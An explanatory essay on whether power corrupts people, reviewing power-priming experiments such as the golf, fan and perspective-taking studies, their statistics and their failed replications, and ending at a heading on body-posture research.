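# Does Power Corrupt? The Psychology of Power After the Replication Crisis

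## What "power corrupts" could mean, and how a finding is checked

"Power corrupts" is the claim that having control over others makes people behave worse. The best-known version comes from Lord Acton, a nineteenth-century English historian, who wrote to Bishop Mandell Creighton that power tends to corrupt and that absolute power corrupts absolutely. The worry goes back at least to Plato, who wanted to bar from office anyone who might be tempted by the chance of private gain, as Sturm and Antonakis (2015) note in *Interpersonal Power*, a review of the research for management scholars.

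Psychologists began running experiments on this question in the 1970s. Over the next four decades they reported that power makes people more selfish, worse at seeing other people's perspectives and quicker to mistreat those below them. In the 2010s, researchers across psychology began systematically repeating published experiments. Many of these attempts, including several on famous power experiments, failed to reproduce the original results, in what became known as the replication crisis. The findings that held up matter for how societies choose and supervise office-holders, and for arguments about artificial intelligence that draw on human experience of power.

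### Power, the sense of power, and status

Power here means asymmetric control over resources or outcomes that other people value. A manager who can cut a clerk's hours has power over the clerk, who cannot cut the manager's. Older definitions were based on influence. The sociologist Max Weber, for example, defined power as the probability of carrying out one's own will despite resistance. In *How Power Affects People*, Guinote (2017) notes that this approach confuses what the powerful person controls with how the other person chooses to react. Under the definition used here, a manager whose staff ignore every instruction still has power over them because the manager sets their pay.

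Sturm and Antonakis think defining power as control over resources is too narrow, since a charismatic leader can influence followers without holding anything they need. They prefer to define power as having the discretion and the means to enforce one's will over others. Their definition covers more cases, but power in the narrower sense is easier to study, because an experimenter can create it in an afternoon and an observer can usually tell who has it.

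The sense of power is a person's feeling of being powerful, which can differ from the power they actually have. Someone who spends five minutes remembering a time in charge may feel powerful while controlling nothing, and a landlord may feel put upon by tenants whose housing the landlord controls. Much of the psychological literature has studied the feeling. Sturm and Antonakis complain that such experiments give participants no actual power, so the results may not apply to people who have it.

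Status, which is also distinct from power, is the respect a person gets from others. A retired judge may have high status and no power, and an official who processes visa applications may have the reverse. Sturm and Antonakis describe research by Blader and Chen in which people with more status treated others more fairly, while people with more power treated others less fairly. A study that does not separate the two could therefore find no effect even if each had one.

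"Power" can also mean either control over other people's outcomes or freedom from others' control over one's own. Many researchers combine the two in a single definition. *From power to action* (Galinsky et al., 2003), an influential set of experiments, treated power as control over resources without social interference. But a person living on a large inheritance may answer to no one and command no one, and a middle manager may decide ten people's bonuses while needing a director's signature for every decision. Ignoring criticism requires only freedom from influence, whereas extorting favours from a subordinate requires power over that subordinate, so evidence about the first kind of conduct does not settle much about the second.

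### Four explanations for the same behaviour

Suppose a restaurant owner promotes a waiter to shift manager. The new manager draws up the rota and divides the pooled tips. Within a few months, the manager is working all the best shifts and keeping slightly more than a fair share of the money. There are at least four possible explanations for this behaviour.

Under the *change* account, the job changed what the manager wants. A waiter who used to care about colleagues was promoted to manager and now sees them as staff to deploy. Most people who quote Acton have this reading in mind.

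According to the *disinhibition* account, power frees people to act on motives they already had. The waiter always wanted more of the tips but held back because of what the others would say, until authority removed that restraint. Pike and Galinsky (2020) argue for a process of this kind in *Power leads to action because it releases the psychological brakes on action*. They argue that power makes failure seem less likely and less painful, and that it makes people less aware of others' perspectives, so the social consequences of acting seem smaller.

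On the *selection* account, the promotion did not change the person. The waiter who cared most about money and control was the one who asked for the job, or the owner mistook pushiness for leadership. Plato's remedy assumes something like this.

Finally, there is *opportunity*. The manager has ordinary motives and ordinary scruples, but now has a cash box whose contents nobody else counts. Many people would have responded as the manager did to a larger gain with less risk of punishment.

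These accounts call for different remedies. Screening candidates for character helps if the problem is selection, but does little if the job itself changes people. Nightly audits work well when the problem is opportunity. So it helps to know what evidence would distinguish the accounts.

Selection is the easiest to isolate. The owner could fill the manager's job by lottery. If managers chosen this way skim as much as managers who applied, the desire for the post cannot explain the skimming. Real organisations rarely assign jobs by lottery, so a correlation between rank and bad conduct is hard to interpret. People inclined to abuse a position may also be the ones who seek it.

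To test whether opportunity explains the skimming, the owner could count the tips every night and see whether it stops. Sturm and Antonakis describe a similar study by Pitesa and Thau, in which powerful people made fewer self-interested decisions when they had to account for how they decided. This is weak evidence for opportunity, because a manager whose motives had changed for the worse would also behave while watched. A better test would be to give the same uncounted cash box to a waiter who has no authority over anyone. If the waiter takes as much as the manager, access to the money explains the behaviour and authority over colleagues adds nothing.

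To tell whether power changes people or only disinhibits them, researchers need to know what those people were like beforehand. If power mainly removes restraints, it should widen existing differences, so that generous waiters become more generous managers and grasping waiters become more grasping ones. If power changes motives, even generous people should start to take more, and some of that change might last after they leave the job. According to Sturm and Antonakis, Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh reported that people who habitually attended to others' needs acted more altruistically when given power, while people who kept a tally of favours acted more selfishly. If that result holds up, it fits disinhibition better than change.

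### The theory that organised the field

Many experiments on power took their predictions from *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2003). The paper builds on an older idea about motivation, that two systems regulate behaviour. The approach system responds to rewards and pushes a person towards them. The inhibition system interrupts what the person is doing and directs attention to threats. The paper argues that powerful people encounter more rewards and fewer constraints, so their approach system is more active, while people without power face more punishment and interference, which activates their inhibition system.

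From this they derived twelve propositions about emotion, attention, thought and behaviour. High power should bring more positive feeling, more attention to rewards, faster and more automatic judgements of people, and less restrained behaviour, including behaviour that others find inappropriate. Low power should bring anxiety, vigilance, careful thought and caution. They also named conditions that could alter these effects, including how secure the powerful person's position is and whether that person has to answer to anyone.

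The theory has elements of both the change and disinhibition accounts. One proposition is that powerful people treat others more as means to their own ends, which sounds like change. Another is that their behaviour becomes more consistent, which is closer to disinhibition. Evidence for the theory would not by itself show that power corrupts, because a person who acts quickly on impulse may be quick to help.

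Researchers interpret the same evidence differently. Guinote argues that power makes people pursue whatever goal is salient more intently, often a goal that comes with their role, and that the appetite for pleasure has little to do with it. Pike and Galinsky, reviewing two decades of work, favored the view that power reduces inhibition over the view that it strengthens the drive to act, and they called for more research on whether power and approach are linked at all.

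The largest test so far is *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* by Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025), a meta-analysis, or statistical pooling, of more than 400 studies. According to *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), an account published by their university's W. P. Carey School of Business, power affects behaviour more through feelings than through thoughts, and it amplifies traits that leaders already have. The second finding would favour disinhibition. The reliability of the pooled figures depends on the underlying studies, because 400 results selected in the same way can agree with one another and still all be too large.

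### How an inflated finding gets into print

Psychologists usually express the result of a two-group experiment as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. At *d* = 0.2, the average person in the treated group scores higher than about 58 per cent of the comparison group, and at *d* = 0.7, higher than about 76 per cent.

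An experiment estimates *d* with error because it samples only some people. With *n* people in each group, the typical size of that error (the standard error) is roughly √(2/*n*). A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. If researchers repeated the study many times, 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true effect. When the interval excludes zero, the result is "statistically significant" by the usual convention, *p* < .05, which means that if there were no true effect, fewer than one study in twenty would find a difference at least this large.

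How many people does a study need? Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and 80 per cent is the customary target. To reach it, the true effect has to lie about 2.8 standard errors from zero: 1.96 to clear the threshold for significance and another 0.84 as a margin for bad luck. Setting *d* / √(2/*n*) equal to 2.8 and solving for *n* gives 15.7/*d*², which rounds to a convenient rule:

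people per group ≈ 16 / *d*²

For *d* = 0.7 that is 16/0.49, or about 33 people per group, and for *d* = 0.2 it is 16/0.04, or 400. Halving the effect size quadruples the number of people needed.

A study that falls short of this number will often miss a real effect, and it will tend to exaggerate any effect it does detect, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse. In an experiment with 18 people per group, for example, the standard error is about 0.33, so only an observed *d* of roughly 0.68 or more can reach significance. If the true effect is 0.2, about 9 per cent of such experiments will come out significant, and every significant result in the right direction will be more than three times the true effect.

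Flexible analysis makes false positives more likely. A researcher who has seen the data can still decide whom to exclude, which outcome to treat as the main one, what to adjust for and when to stop collecting. When there is no real effect, one test has a 5 per cent chance of giving a false positive, and five independent tests have a 23 per cent chance of giving at least one. Honest researchers can do this too, because each choice can seem sensible at the time.

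Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) checked every claim in a sample of 200 social-science papers and estimated that 2,747 of 3,066 claims, or 90 per cent, were statistically significant. A field that reported every result could reach that rate only if nearly all its hypotheses were true and nearly all its studies had ample statistical power.

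Researchers have answers to each of these problems. Larger samples shrink the error. Preregistration, which means publicly fixing the hypotheses and analyses before anyone sees the data, removes most of the flexibility. A direct replication follows the original method as closely as possible to test whether the result recurs. A conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different method. It can show that the idea holds more widely, but its failures are easy to dismiss. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, who writes the blog Replication Index, charges that social psychologists long called an effect robust when a conceptual replication worked, but blamed the new context and left the study unpublished when it failed.

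Context sometimes matters. When true effects differ between studies, results vary more than chance would produce. This is called heterogeneity, and where it is high, two well-run studies can disagree and both be right. A finding can also replicate and still be wrong. In a demand effect, for example, participants guess what the researcher wants and supply it, and participants in a faithful repeat of the study may do the same.

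### A worked example: power and golf

*Bullseye! How power improves motor performance* (Burgmer and Englich, 2013, online 2012) shows how much of this a reader can check from the original paper alone. Burgmer and Englich asked 41 students to write about either a time they had power over someone or an ordinary encounter from the day before. Each student then took eight putts at a golf hole from 150 centimetres and got a sweet for each success. The researchers excluded two students for breaking the rules and three for suspecting that the two tasks were connected, and they report that including the five did not change the pattern. Among the remaining 36, the power group sank an average of 3.28 putts and the control group 2.28, a significant difference (*p* = .04, *d* = 0.71).

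The 95 per cent interval around that figure runs from 0.03 to 1.38. The data were therefore compatible both with an effect on putting too small to notice and with one that lifts the average player who remembered power above more than 90 per cent of the control group.

The means and test statistic imply 18 people per group, as in the illustration above. With groups of that size, an observed effect below about 0.68 cannot reach significance, so any significant result had to be about as large as the one reported, whatever the true effect was. Even if the true effect had been 0.71, an identical repeat would have had only about a 54 per cent chance of reaching significance.

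Burgmer and Englich's second experiment supports their finding. Forty-seven students solved a word puzzle containing words about either power or powerlessness and then threw darts, and the power group did better (*d* = 0.73, *p* = .02). Pooling the two experiments gives a more reassuring interval of 0.27 to 1.15. Still, the main tests across the paper gave *p*-values of .04, .02 and .03. When an effect is real and statistical power is adequate, more than half of the results should fall below .01, so a cluster just under .05 is a mild warning. The size of the effect also raises a question of plausibility, because it implies that the control group was putting far below its ability and that a few minutes of writing would have made up the difference.

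Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, then tested the claim on several hundred more people. Two experiments repeated the golf task. The second doubled the distance because the American students had found the first too easy. Two others ran online and used mirror tracing, in which a person traces a figure while the screen shows their movements reversed.

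| Experiment | People analysed | *d* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original golf study | 36 | 0.71 | 0.03 to 1.38 |
| Golf replication, 150 cm | 73 | 0.12 | −0.34 to 0.58 |
| Golf replication, 300 cm | 70 | 0.39 | −0.10 to 0.86 |
| Mirror tracing after recall task | 149 | 0.01 | −0.31 to 0.34 |
| Mirror tracing after word puzzle, standard figures | 161 | −0.01 | −0.32 to 0.30 |
| Mirror tracing after word puzzle, harder figures | 151 | 0.11 | −0.21 to 0.43 |
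| All four replication experiments pooled | 603 | 0.09 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| Replications and original experiments pooled | 685 | 0.19 | 0.001 to 0.38 |

The pooled replication estimate of 0.09 rules out anything near 0.71, but not a small benefit. By the rule of thumb, detecting an effect of 0.09 would take nearly 2,000 people per group. The pooled estimate also depends heavily on the mirror-tracing experiments, which are conceptual replications and test a rather different skill. Weighting the two golf experiments by their precision gives about 0.25, with an interval of roughly −0.08 to 0.58. That still excludes the original estimate, but it makes a modest effect on golf more plausible than the pooled estimate does. However, the mirror-tracing experiments were preregistered and the golf replications were not.

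The interval in the bottom row of the table barely excludes zero, which is weak support for an effect. That row includes the original estimates without adjustment, although studies that small could hardly have yielded a positive finding without overestimating the effect. Cusack and colleagues found no significant heterogeneity across the results (*p* = .17), but with intervals this wide the test would miss a good deal of it.

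Their data also show that one analytic choice can reverse a small result. In the first golf replication, men putted better than women and made up 36 per cent of the power group but 11 per cent of the control group. The power group led by 0.2 putts before adjustment for gender and trailed by 0.2 after it, though neither difference was close to significant. There were also signs of demand effects. Of the 11 people dropped from the first online experiment because they guessed the hypothesis, 10 had been writing about power.

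### How often untested findings hold up

The golf study might not be typical. For a broader test, Tyner and colleagues drew papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 social and behavioural science journals and tried to replicate positive claims from 164 of them. The replications were large, with median statistical power of 99.6 per cent to detect the original effect. They gave a significant result in the original direction for 49.3 per cent of all the papers and 49.0 per cent of the 58 in psychology. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, which in terms of *d* is a fall from about 0.5 to about 0.2. An experimenter who expected the published effect would therefore plan for 64 people per group but need 400.

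The replication rate depends on what counts as success. Across thirteen measures, it ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. The highest figure came from pooling each replication with its original study. The golf study passes on that measure by a thousandth of a standard deviation but fails on the usual one.

A single replication can miss a real effect, or differ from the original in some way that matters, so a replication rate of one half does not mean that half of all findings are false. On Replication Index, Schimmack reanalysed this project together with an earlier one and estimated that at most about 6 per cent of the original significant results were false positives, though the uncertainty extends to 26 per cent. On this analysis, most failures came from real effects that were much smaller than first reported. Schimmack also found that the strength of the original evidence matters a great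 deal. Of 24 very strong results that later teams repeated closely, 21 replicated, while results not far past the significance threshold replicated less often than a statistical model of their strength predicted.

One in two is therefore a fair starting estimate of the chance that a published finding about power that nobody has retested would replicate. That estimate is probably too high for a small experiment with a *p*-value just under .05. Most research on power comes from social psychology, where an earlier large project replicated only about a quarter of the results it tried.

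## Experiments that make people feel powerful by recall or word tasks

The golfers in Burgmer and Englich's study had no control over anyone, but had written about a time when they did. Much of the best-known research on power uses this method, power priming, in which a short task raises or lowers people's sense of power and the researcher then looks for a change in behaviour. Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021), in *The problem of demand effects in power studies*, report that 54 per cent of the manipulations in 399 published experiments relied on priming. The method is cheap and raises few ethical worries. It also avoids a problem with assigned roles, where a student told to play the manager may simply act as managers are supposed to.

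### How the tasks work

The standard recall task comes from Galinsky et al. Researchers randomly assign participants to a high-power group, a low-power group or, in some studies, a control group, and give them written instructions. The high-power group describes "a particular incident in which you had power over another individual", where power means controlling whether someone gets what they want or being in a position to evaluate them. The low-power group describes an incident in which someone else had that kind of power over them. Both groups have 19 lines to write what happened and how it felt. Control participants describe their previous day. Everyone then does what looks like an unrelated task, and the researcher measures what they do.

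The idea behind recall tasks is that when people remember a time when they had power, the habits that went with it return, and those habits carry over into whatever they do next.

To check that the task worked, researchers often have someone rate the essays for how much power the writer had. In one of the 2003 experiments, high-power essays averaged 5.85 out of 7 and low-power essays 2.33. This confirms that people followed the instructions, but someone can accurately describe a time they had power without feeling more powerful afterward.

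In word tasks, participants instead fill in the missing letters of about twenty words, such as CONT_OLL_NG or OB_DIE_T. One group gets words about dominance, another gets words about subordination, and a control group gets words unrelated to power. Galinsky et al. describe an early example in which Bargh and colleagues (1995) found that completing power-related words led men with a predisposition towards sexual harassment to view women in sexual terms. If that result is sound, it fits the idea that power disinhibits people better than the idea that power changes them, because the words brought out a predisposition the men already had.

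### Moving the fan, and giving to the pool

Galinsky et al. wanted to show that power makes people act, whatever the action. In their best-known experiment, 66 undergraduates wrote about a memory of having power or of lacking it, then went one by one into a room where a fan was blowing straight at the chair. Nobody had told them whether they could touch the fan, and a hidden camera recorded what they did. Of the 59 people with usable data, 18 of the 26 who had recalled power (69 per cent) moved the fan or turned it off, compared with 14 of the 33 who had recalled powerlessness (42 per cent).

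The result only just reached significance (*p* = .04), and the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 51 percentage points. A common correction for small samples raises the *p*-value to about .07. Recalling a memory was also only part of the manipulation. In the room with the fan, the high-power group divided lottery tickets for a $300 restaurant coupon between themselves and another participant, while the low-power group guessed how someone else would divide them. This task gave the high-power group a little actual authority and reminded the low-power group that they had none. Later accounts, including one co-written by Galinsky, describe the experiment as showing the effect of recalling power.

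The third experiment in the paper used the memory alone and included a control group. It also bears more directly on corruption, because players' actions could help or harm other people. Galinsky et al. had 155 business students play one of two games with a shared pool of points. In one game, each player could take up to ten points from the pool. In the other, the pool was in debt and each player could contribute up to ten of their own points. Points improved a player's chance of winning a $50 voucher, but if the pool failed, nobody could win.

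| Average points per round | Recalled power | Control | Recalled powerlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from the pool | 7.20 | 6.70 | 6.33 |
| Given to the pool | 5.38 | 4.14 | 3.84 |

As predicted, people who had recalled having power moved more points across both games than either of the other groups. In separate analyses, the three groups differed significantly in the giving game (*p* = .03) but not in the taking game (*p* = .28). The two patterns did not reliably differ from each other, so the data do not establish that power affects giving more than taking. Still, the clearest effect in this founding paper is that students who remembered having power gave more to a common fund.

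### Seeing another person's point of view

A second paper from the same group, *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), gave more support to the idea that power corrupts. Galinsky, Magee, Inesi and Gruenfeld argued that power makes people worse at seeing how things look to others. In Experiment 1, participants did the recall task and then drew a capital E on their foreheads. An E that reads correctly to the person drawing it looks backwards to anyone facing them, so its direction indicates whose viewpoint that person has taken. People who had recalled power were more likely to draw the E so that it read correctly from their own viewpoint.

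In Experiment 2a, 42 students read a story in which a colleague takes them to a restaurant that the colleague's friend recommended. The meal is bad, and the colleague emails the friend to say that the restaurant was "marvelous, just marvelous". The students know this is sarcasm, but the friend does not know how the evening went. The students rated how sincere the message would seem to the friend. Those who set aside their own knowledge should expect the friend to take it at face value. Students who had recalled power gave lower sincerity ratings (3.74) than those who had recalled powerlessness (4.84). The effect was large (*d* = 0.77), but its confidence interval ran from 0.12 to 1.41.

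*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated only Experiment 2a from the paper, with 2,969 people from 20 university participant pools and an online sample. The average ratings were 3.75 after recalling power and 3.80 after recalling powerlessness, which gives *d* = 0.03 with an interval from −0.04 to 0.10. A study of that size would detect an effect of 0.1 about four times in five. If power has any influence on how people read this email, it is less than a seventh of what the original reported.

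Two results suggest that fatigue did not hide a real effect in the retest. Tired students might have skimmed, since the experiment was one of ten in a session lasting about half an hour, but the same participants showed a strong Stroop effect, a standard slowing of responses when a colour word appears in ink of another colour (*d* = 0.88). People who wrote longer memories also showed no larger effect of power than people who wrote short ones. The team had asked the original researchers for their materials and advice on adapting the procedures, and it thanks Galinsky and Inesi for their suggestions.

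The forehead experiment has had less attention. In the conference poster *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) repeated it in person and ran online versions with American and British participants. Only the online American sample leaned in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio was 0.85 (interval 0.55 to 1.33), where 1 means power made no difference. That rules out a doubling or halving of the odds but leaves room for a modest effect. Few people are likely to come across the poster. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, the entry for the 2006 paper in a public atlas of replications, lists only Many Labs 3.

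Other priming experiments had already found the opposite. According to Scholl and colleagues, Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall (2009) found that power made people more sensitive to others' feelings, while Van Kleef and colleagues (2008) linked it to less compassion. One of the 2009 experiments used a word task. Power may have different effects in different circumstances, but small studies of an effect near zero would also produce significant results in both directions.

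### What a missing control group hides

The restaurant experiment compared people who recalled having power with people who recalled lacking it, and had no neutral group. So a difference could mean that remembering power made people self-centred, or that remembering powerlessness made them unusually attentive to what others know. Only the first would support the claim that power corrupts.

Both groups in Many Labs 3 scored about 3.75 on average, almost exactly the same as the high-power group in the original 2006 experiment. The original group that recalled powerlessness differed from these three. Comparing raw averages across different samples is rough, but it suggests that if either memory had an effect in the original experiment, it was more likely the memory of powerlessness.

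This design is standard. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, sorted 399 studies from 153 articles by which groups each study compared.

| Groups compared | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High power and low power only | 257 | 64.4% |
| High power, low power and control | 68 | 17.0% |
| High power and control | 71 | 17.8% |
| Low power and control | 3 | 0.8% |

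They then looked at how researchers explained results in the studies that compared only high and low power. Of the studies with a discussion, 52.5 per cent attributed the effect to high power, which the design cannot justify. Another 28.1 per cent attributed it equally to high and low power, 6.2 per cent attributed it to low power, and the rest did not attribute it to either.

A study may be right to attribute an effect to power even if its design doesn't justify the claim. In the 2003 pool games, which did have a control group, people who recalled powerlessness behaved much like people who described their previous day, while people who recalled power behaved differently. The same paper's blackjack experiment, which gave participants real roles as managers or subordinates, found a similar pattern. Twelve of 13 managers asked for another card, compared with 11 of 19 subordinates (58 per cent)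 and 59 per cent of a group with no role. The group with no role took part separately, so the comparison with it is weaker than a randomised one.

A missing control group can also hide an effect. Schaerer and colleagues ran two large experiments, one of them preregistered, on action and on objectification, or treating people as tools for one's own goals. Low-power participants took less action than high-power ones, in line with the 2003 paper, but the two groups objectified others to the same extent. Schaerer and colleagues had argued that any unequal relationship makes people on both sides think about what they can get out of it. If so, comparing only the powerful with the powerless would show no difference and wrongly suggest that power has nothing to do with objectification. Part of what looks like corruption in bosses would also be present in their subordinates.

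Even a control group is an imperfect baseline here, because an account of yesterday is usually duller than an account of having power. In the fan experiment, the high-power essays described more action than the low-power essays. Galinsky et al. found that this difference did not explain their result, but memories of power also differ from memories of an ordinary day in pride, vividness and many other ways.

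### Do the tasks make people feel powerful?

If power frees people from worrying about their reputation, that would explain a good deal of misconduct, since bosses who don't need to care what subordinates think have one less reason to behave well. Imada, Hopthrow and Zibell (2023), in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, tested this idea in three preregistered studies, each with a control group. They also asked participants how powerful they felt, so the studies tested whether the tasks made people feel powerful.

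Study 1 gave the recall task to university students online, and Study 2 gave the word task to British adults. In both, the groups barely differed in how powerful they felt. In Study 1, the students who had recalled having power even reported feeling slightly less powerful than those who had recalled being powerless. Imada and colleagues suspected that the students had rushed, because the median student took 139 seconds in total to read the instructions, remember and write. The wording of the questions about power also suited a lasting trait better than a passing feeling.

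For Study 3, the researchers asked detailed questions about the remembered event, advertised a longer survey and added the word "currently" to the questions about power. This time the high-power memory made people feel more powerful, but the low-power memory did not make people feel significantly less powerful than the control group.

| Average on a scale of 1 to 7 | High power | Control | Low power |
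|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of power, Study 1 (recall, 283 people) | 4.50 | 4.52 | 4.64 |
| Sense of power, Study 2 (words, 288 people) | 4.52 | 4.38 | 4.43 |
| Sense of power, Study 3 (fuller recall, 258 people) | 4.77 | 4.37 | 4.21 |
| Reputational concern, Study 1 | 5.27 | 5.16 | 5.37 |
| Reputational concern, Study 2 | 4.99 | 5.01 | 5.05 |
| Reputational concern, Study 3 | 5.10 | 5.00 | 4.99 |

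Study 3 is the most informative about reputation, because its power group did feel more powerful than its control group, by about 0.4 standard deviations. The power group was also slightly more concerned about what others thought, and the interval around that difference excludes a reduction of more than about 0.2 standard deviations. In all three studies, feeling powerful was almost uncorrelated with worrying about reputation.

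Studies 1 and 2 provide little evidence about reputation, because the task did not change participants' sense of power and so could not test its effects. They matter more for interpreting older work, because a researcher could easily have left such a study unpublished as a failed manipulation. According to Imada and colleagues, *Does Power Increase Self-Control?* (Heller and Ullrich, 2017) contained the first published null effect of the recall task from an adequately large study, fourteen years after the task was introduced.

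Imada and colleagues defend the hypothesis with two arguments. First, people who think of power as responsibility may care about reputation as much as anyone. Second, power should free bosses from worry because the people below them cannot retaliate, but privately recalling a time in charge does not take away anyone's ability to retaliate. The second argument applies well beyond reputation, because a recall task also cannot create any opportunity for misconduct.

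### Risk-taking and the problem of the helpful participant

Another weakness of the recall task is that it encourages the kind of guessing seen in the golf replications, because participants read a definition of "power" in the instructions and then write an essay about it.

Khademi and colleagues measured how often participants guessed the hypothesis in an online experiment with 1,632 people. Some did a priming task, while others had actual control over other people's resources. They distributed lottery tickets among five others and could keep none, and were compared with observers who watched but had no say. The instructions for the ticket task never mentioned power. Before the main measure, some participants also answered questions about how powerful they felt, as is common in this research. Both the priming task and these questions substantially raised the share of people who guessed the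 hypothesis.

Khademi and colleagues tested whether power increases risk-taking, as earlier experiments had found. They asked people how willing they were to take risks, and gave them two tasks in which their choices affected their pay. Power had a small effect on people's stated willingness to take risks and no significant effect on their choices in either task.

Demand effects would produce this pattern, because people can describe themselves as bold without risking anything. Alternatively, feeling powerful may change how people see themselves, but not enough to make them risk money. Either way, evidence from questionnaires and imaginary scenarios doesn't reliably show what powerful people would do when something is at stake. Much of the research on power and misconduct has used such measures.

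### The defence that the memory must come easily

Defenders of the recall task explain its failures by how hard people find it to remember having power. In *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, including Galinsky (2017), argue that people treat this effort as information about themselves. Someone who easily remembers an occasion of having power concludes that they are the sort of person who has it, while someone who has to search for one concludes the opposite, and the task may even backfire.

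The idea comes from a classic 1991 experiment by Schwarz and colleagues. People who had to list twelve examples of their own assertiveness rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to list six, apparently because finding twelve was hard.

In three of their four experiments, Lammers and colleagues gave people the recall task, measured an outcome and then asked how easy it had been to remember. The outcomes were confidence (97 people), how long people would defy a landlord who wanted them out (146 people) and how acceptable it would be to speed when late for an appointment (100 people). In each case, power had a larger effect among people who found the memory easy to recall. In the remaining experiment, the researchers controlled the difficulty by asking 202 people to describe either two episodes or eight. They report that the effect of power again depended on how easy it was to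 remember.

Averaged over all participants, power had no significant effect on defying the landlord (*p* = .49) or on speeding (*p* = .28). The average participant in those two experiments rated the memory as fairly easy to recall, at more than 5 out of 7. A clear effect appeared only among people whose ratings were about one standard deviation higher, at roughly 6.5. On this account, the task works for people who find the memory almost effortless but not for a typical volunteer. That is hard to reconcile with the original experiments, which reported average effects in small groups without sorting participants by ease of recall.

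Surprisingly, ease of recall in the speeding experiment mattered almost entirely among people who recalled being powerless. Calculations from the coefficients that Lammers and colleagues report show that, in this group, people were stricter about speeding by 0.9 points on a seven-point scale for each standard deviation of ease. Among people who recalled having power, the difference was only about 0.1 points. The theory predicts some effect in the low-power group too, since an easy memory of powerlessness should make a person feel powerless. But people who can readily think of such occasions may also be used to following rules. Because the researchers did not control who found the task easy, these data cannot separate the two possibilities.

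The fourth experiment was meant to solve that problem by assigning difficulty at random, but the groups asked to describe two episodes ended up with 116 people and the groups asked to describe eight ended up with 86. Chance would rarely produce such an imbalance. Some people may have given up on the harder task, which would mean the groups were no longer comparable.

Imada and colleagues tested the defence in their Study 3, using the same questions about ease. If an easy memory works by leading people to conclude that they are powerful, it should have its strongest effect on the sense of power, but they detected no effect there (*p* = .70 for the interaction). Ease did interact with the task in predicting reputational concern, but no group differed significantly from the control group at low, average or high ease. The defence has therefore failed its most direct outside test, although a sample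 of 258 is modest for detecting an interaction.

The question in the speeding experiment came from *Power Increases Hypocrisy* (Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky, 2010), which made the famous claim that power makes people stricter in their moral reasoning and laxer in their behaviour. The 2017 result, a difference of 0.32 points with an interval from −0.27 to 0.91, is compatible with no effect and with a moderate one. Hypocrisy is a gap between how people judge others and what they allow themselves. The 2017 experiment measured only what people would allow themselves, so it is not a direct replication.

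### Control over others and freedom from others

Lammers, Stoker and Stapel (2009) used recall tasks to compare social power (influence over other people) with personal power (freedom from other people's influence). They reported that, in an experiment with 113 people, the two had opposite effects on stereotyping but similar effects on behavioural approach, the readiness to pursue rewards.

*Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* (Mayiwar and Lai, 2019) repeated the experiment with 295 people. As in the original, those who recalled social power stereotyped less than those who recalled personal power. But the effects were considerably smaller, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The effects on behavioural approach did not replicate.

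The original researchers disagreed in an invited reply, *Social and Personal Power*, which argues that the new results largely support the old ones because the two kinds of power again produced different levels of stereotyping and similar levels of approach. It also argues that an unreliable measure weakened the stereotyping result, and that a change in the instructions explains the missing effects on approach.

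The reply's point about stereotyping is fair, since noise in a measure does shrink an effect, and the difference between the two kinds of power was in the predicted direction. The argument about approach is much weaker. Two groups will show similar levels of approach if both memories increase it, but also if neither does. Only a comparison with the control group can distinguish these cases, and Mayiwar and Lai found no difference from that group. There is still some evidence that thinking about control over others leads to less stereotyping than thinking about one's own independence, but we can't tell which memory was responsible. Either way, this fits poorly with the view that control over others is the part of power that corrupts.

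Diederik Stapel, who co-wrote the original work, admitted in 2011 to fabricating research data. He also co-wrote the 2010 hypocrisy paper and a 2009 study that used a word task to influence moral thinking. Readers therefore have good reason to give more weight to replications by outsiders, such as Mayiwar and Lai's, than to the original reports, although Stapel's name on a paper does not show that its data are false, because the data may have come from a co-author.

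### The wider record of priming

Power priming is one of many kinds of experiment in which a small cue is supposed to change behaviour. Many Labs 3 retested two others. In the original studies, students holding a heavier clipboard thought an issue was more important, and people who had read about a warm-hearted person felt the room was warmer. The retests, each with more than two thousand participants, found effects of *d* = 0.03 and *d* = 0.01.

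Those failures are typical. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications of 49 priming findings. When the replication team included at least one original author, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded, with an average effect of 0.40. When it included none, 0 of 52 succeeded, and the average effect was 0.002, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.03.

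Original authors may know how to run their experiments properly, or they may be more inclined to make choices that favour the expected answer. We can't tell which from the record alone. But lack of know-how doesn't convincingly explain the failure to replicate the effect of power on perspective-taking, since the replicators had sought the original team's advice.

This record counts more heavily against word tasks than against the recall task. Word tasks are much closer to incidental cues, such as a clipboard's weight, because their whole effect depends on a few completed words. Someone holding a clipboard doesn't know that its weight is supposed to matter, but someone doing the recall task spends minutes on a personal memory, often an emotional one, and knows exactly what it is about. Remembering a sad event can make people sad, so it is quite plausible that remembering a powerful moment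 makes them feel powerful, and Imada and colleagues' Study 3 suggests that a careful version of the task does. It is doubtful whether this passing feeling then changes how they treat other people.

The recall task is more believable than a heavy clipboard, but the features that make it so also make its purpose easier to guess. Khademi and colleagues therefore advise researchers to stop using manipulations that invite guessing and to measure choices with real consequences. Imada and colleagues similarly recommend economic games in which some participants can actually control resources and punish others.

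## Experiments on expansive body posture

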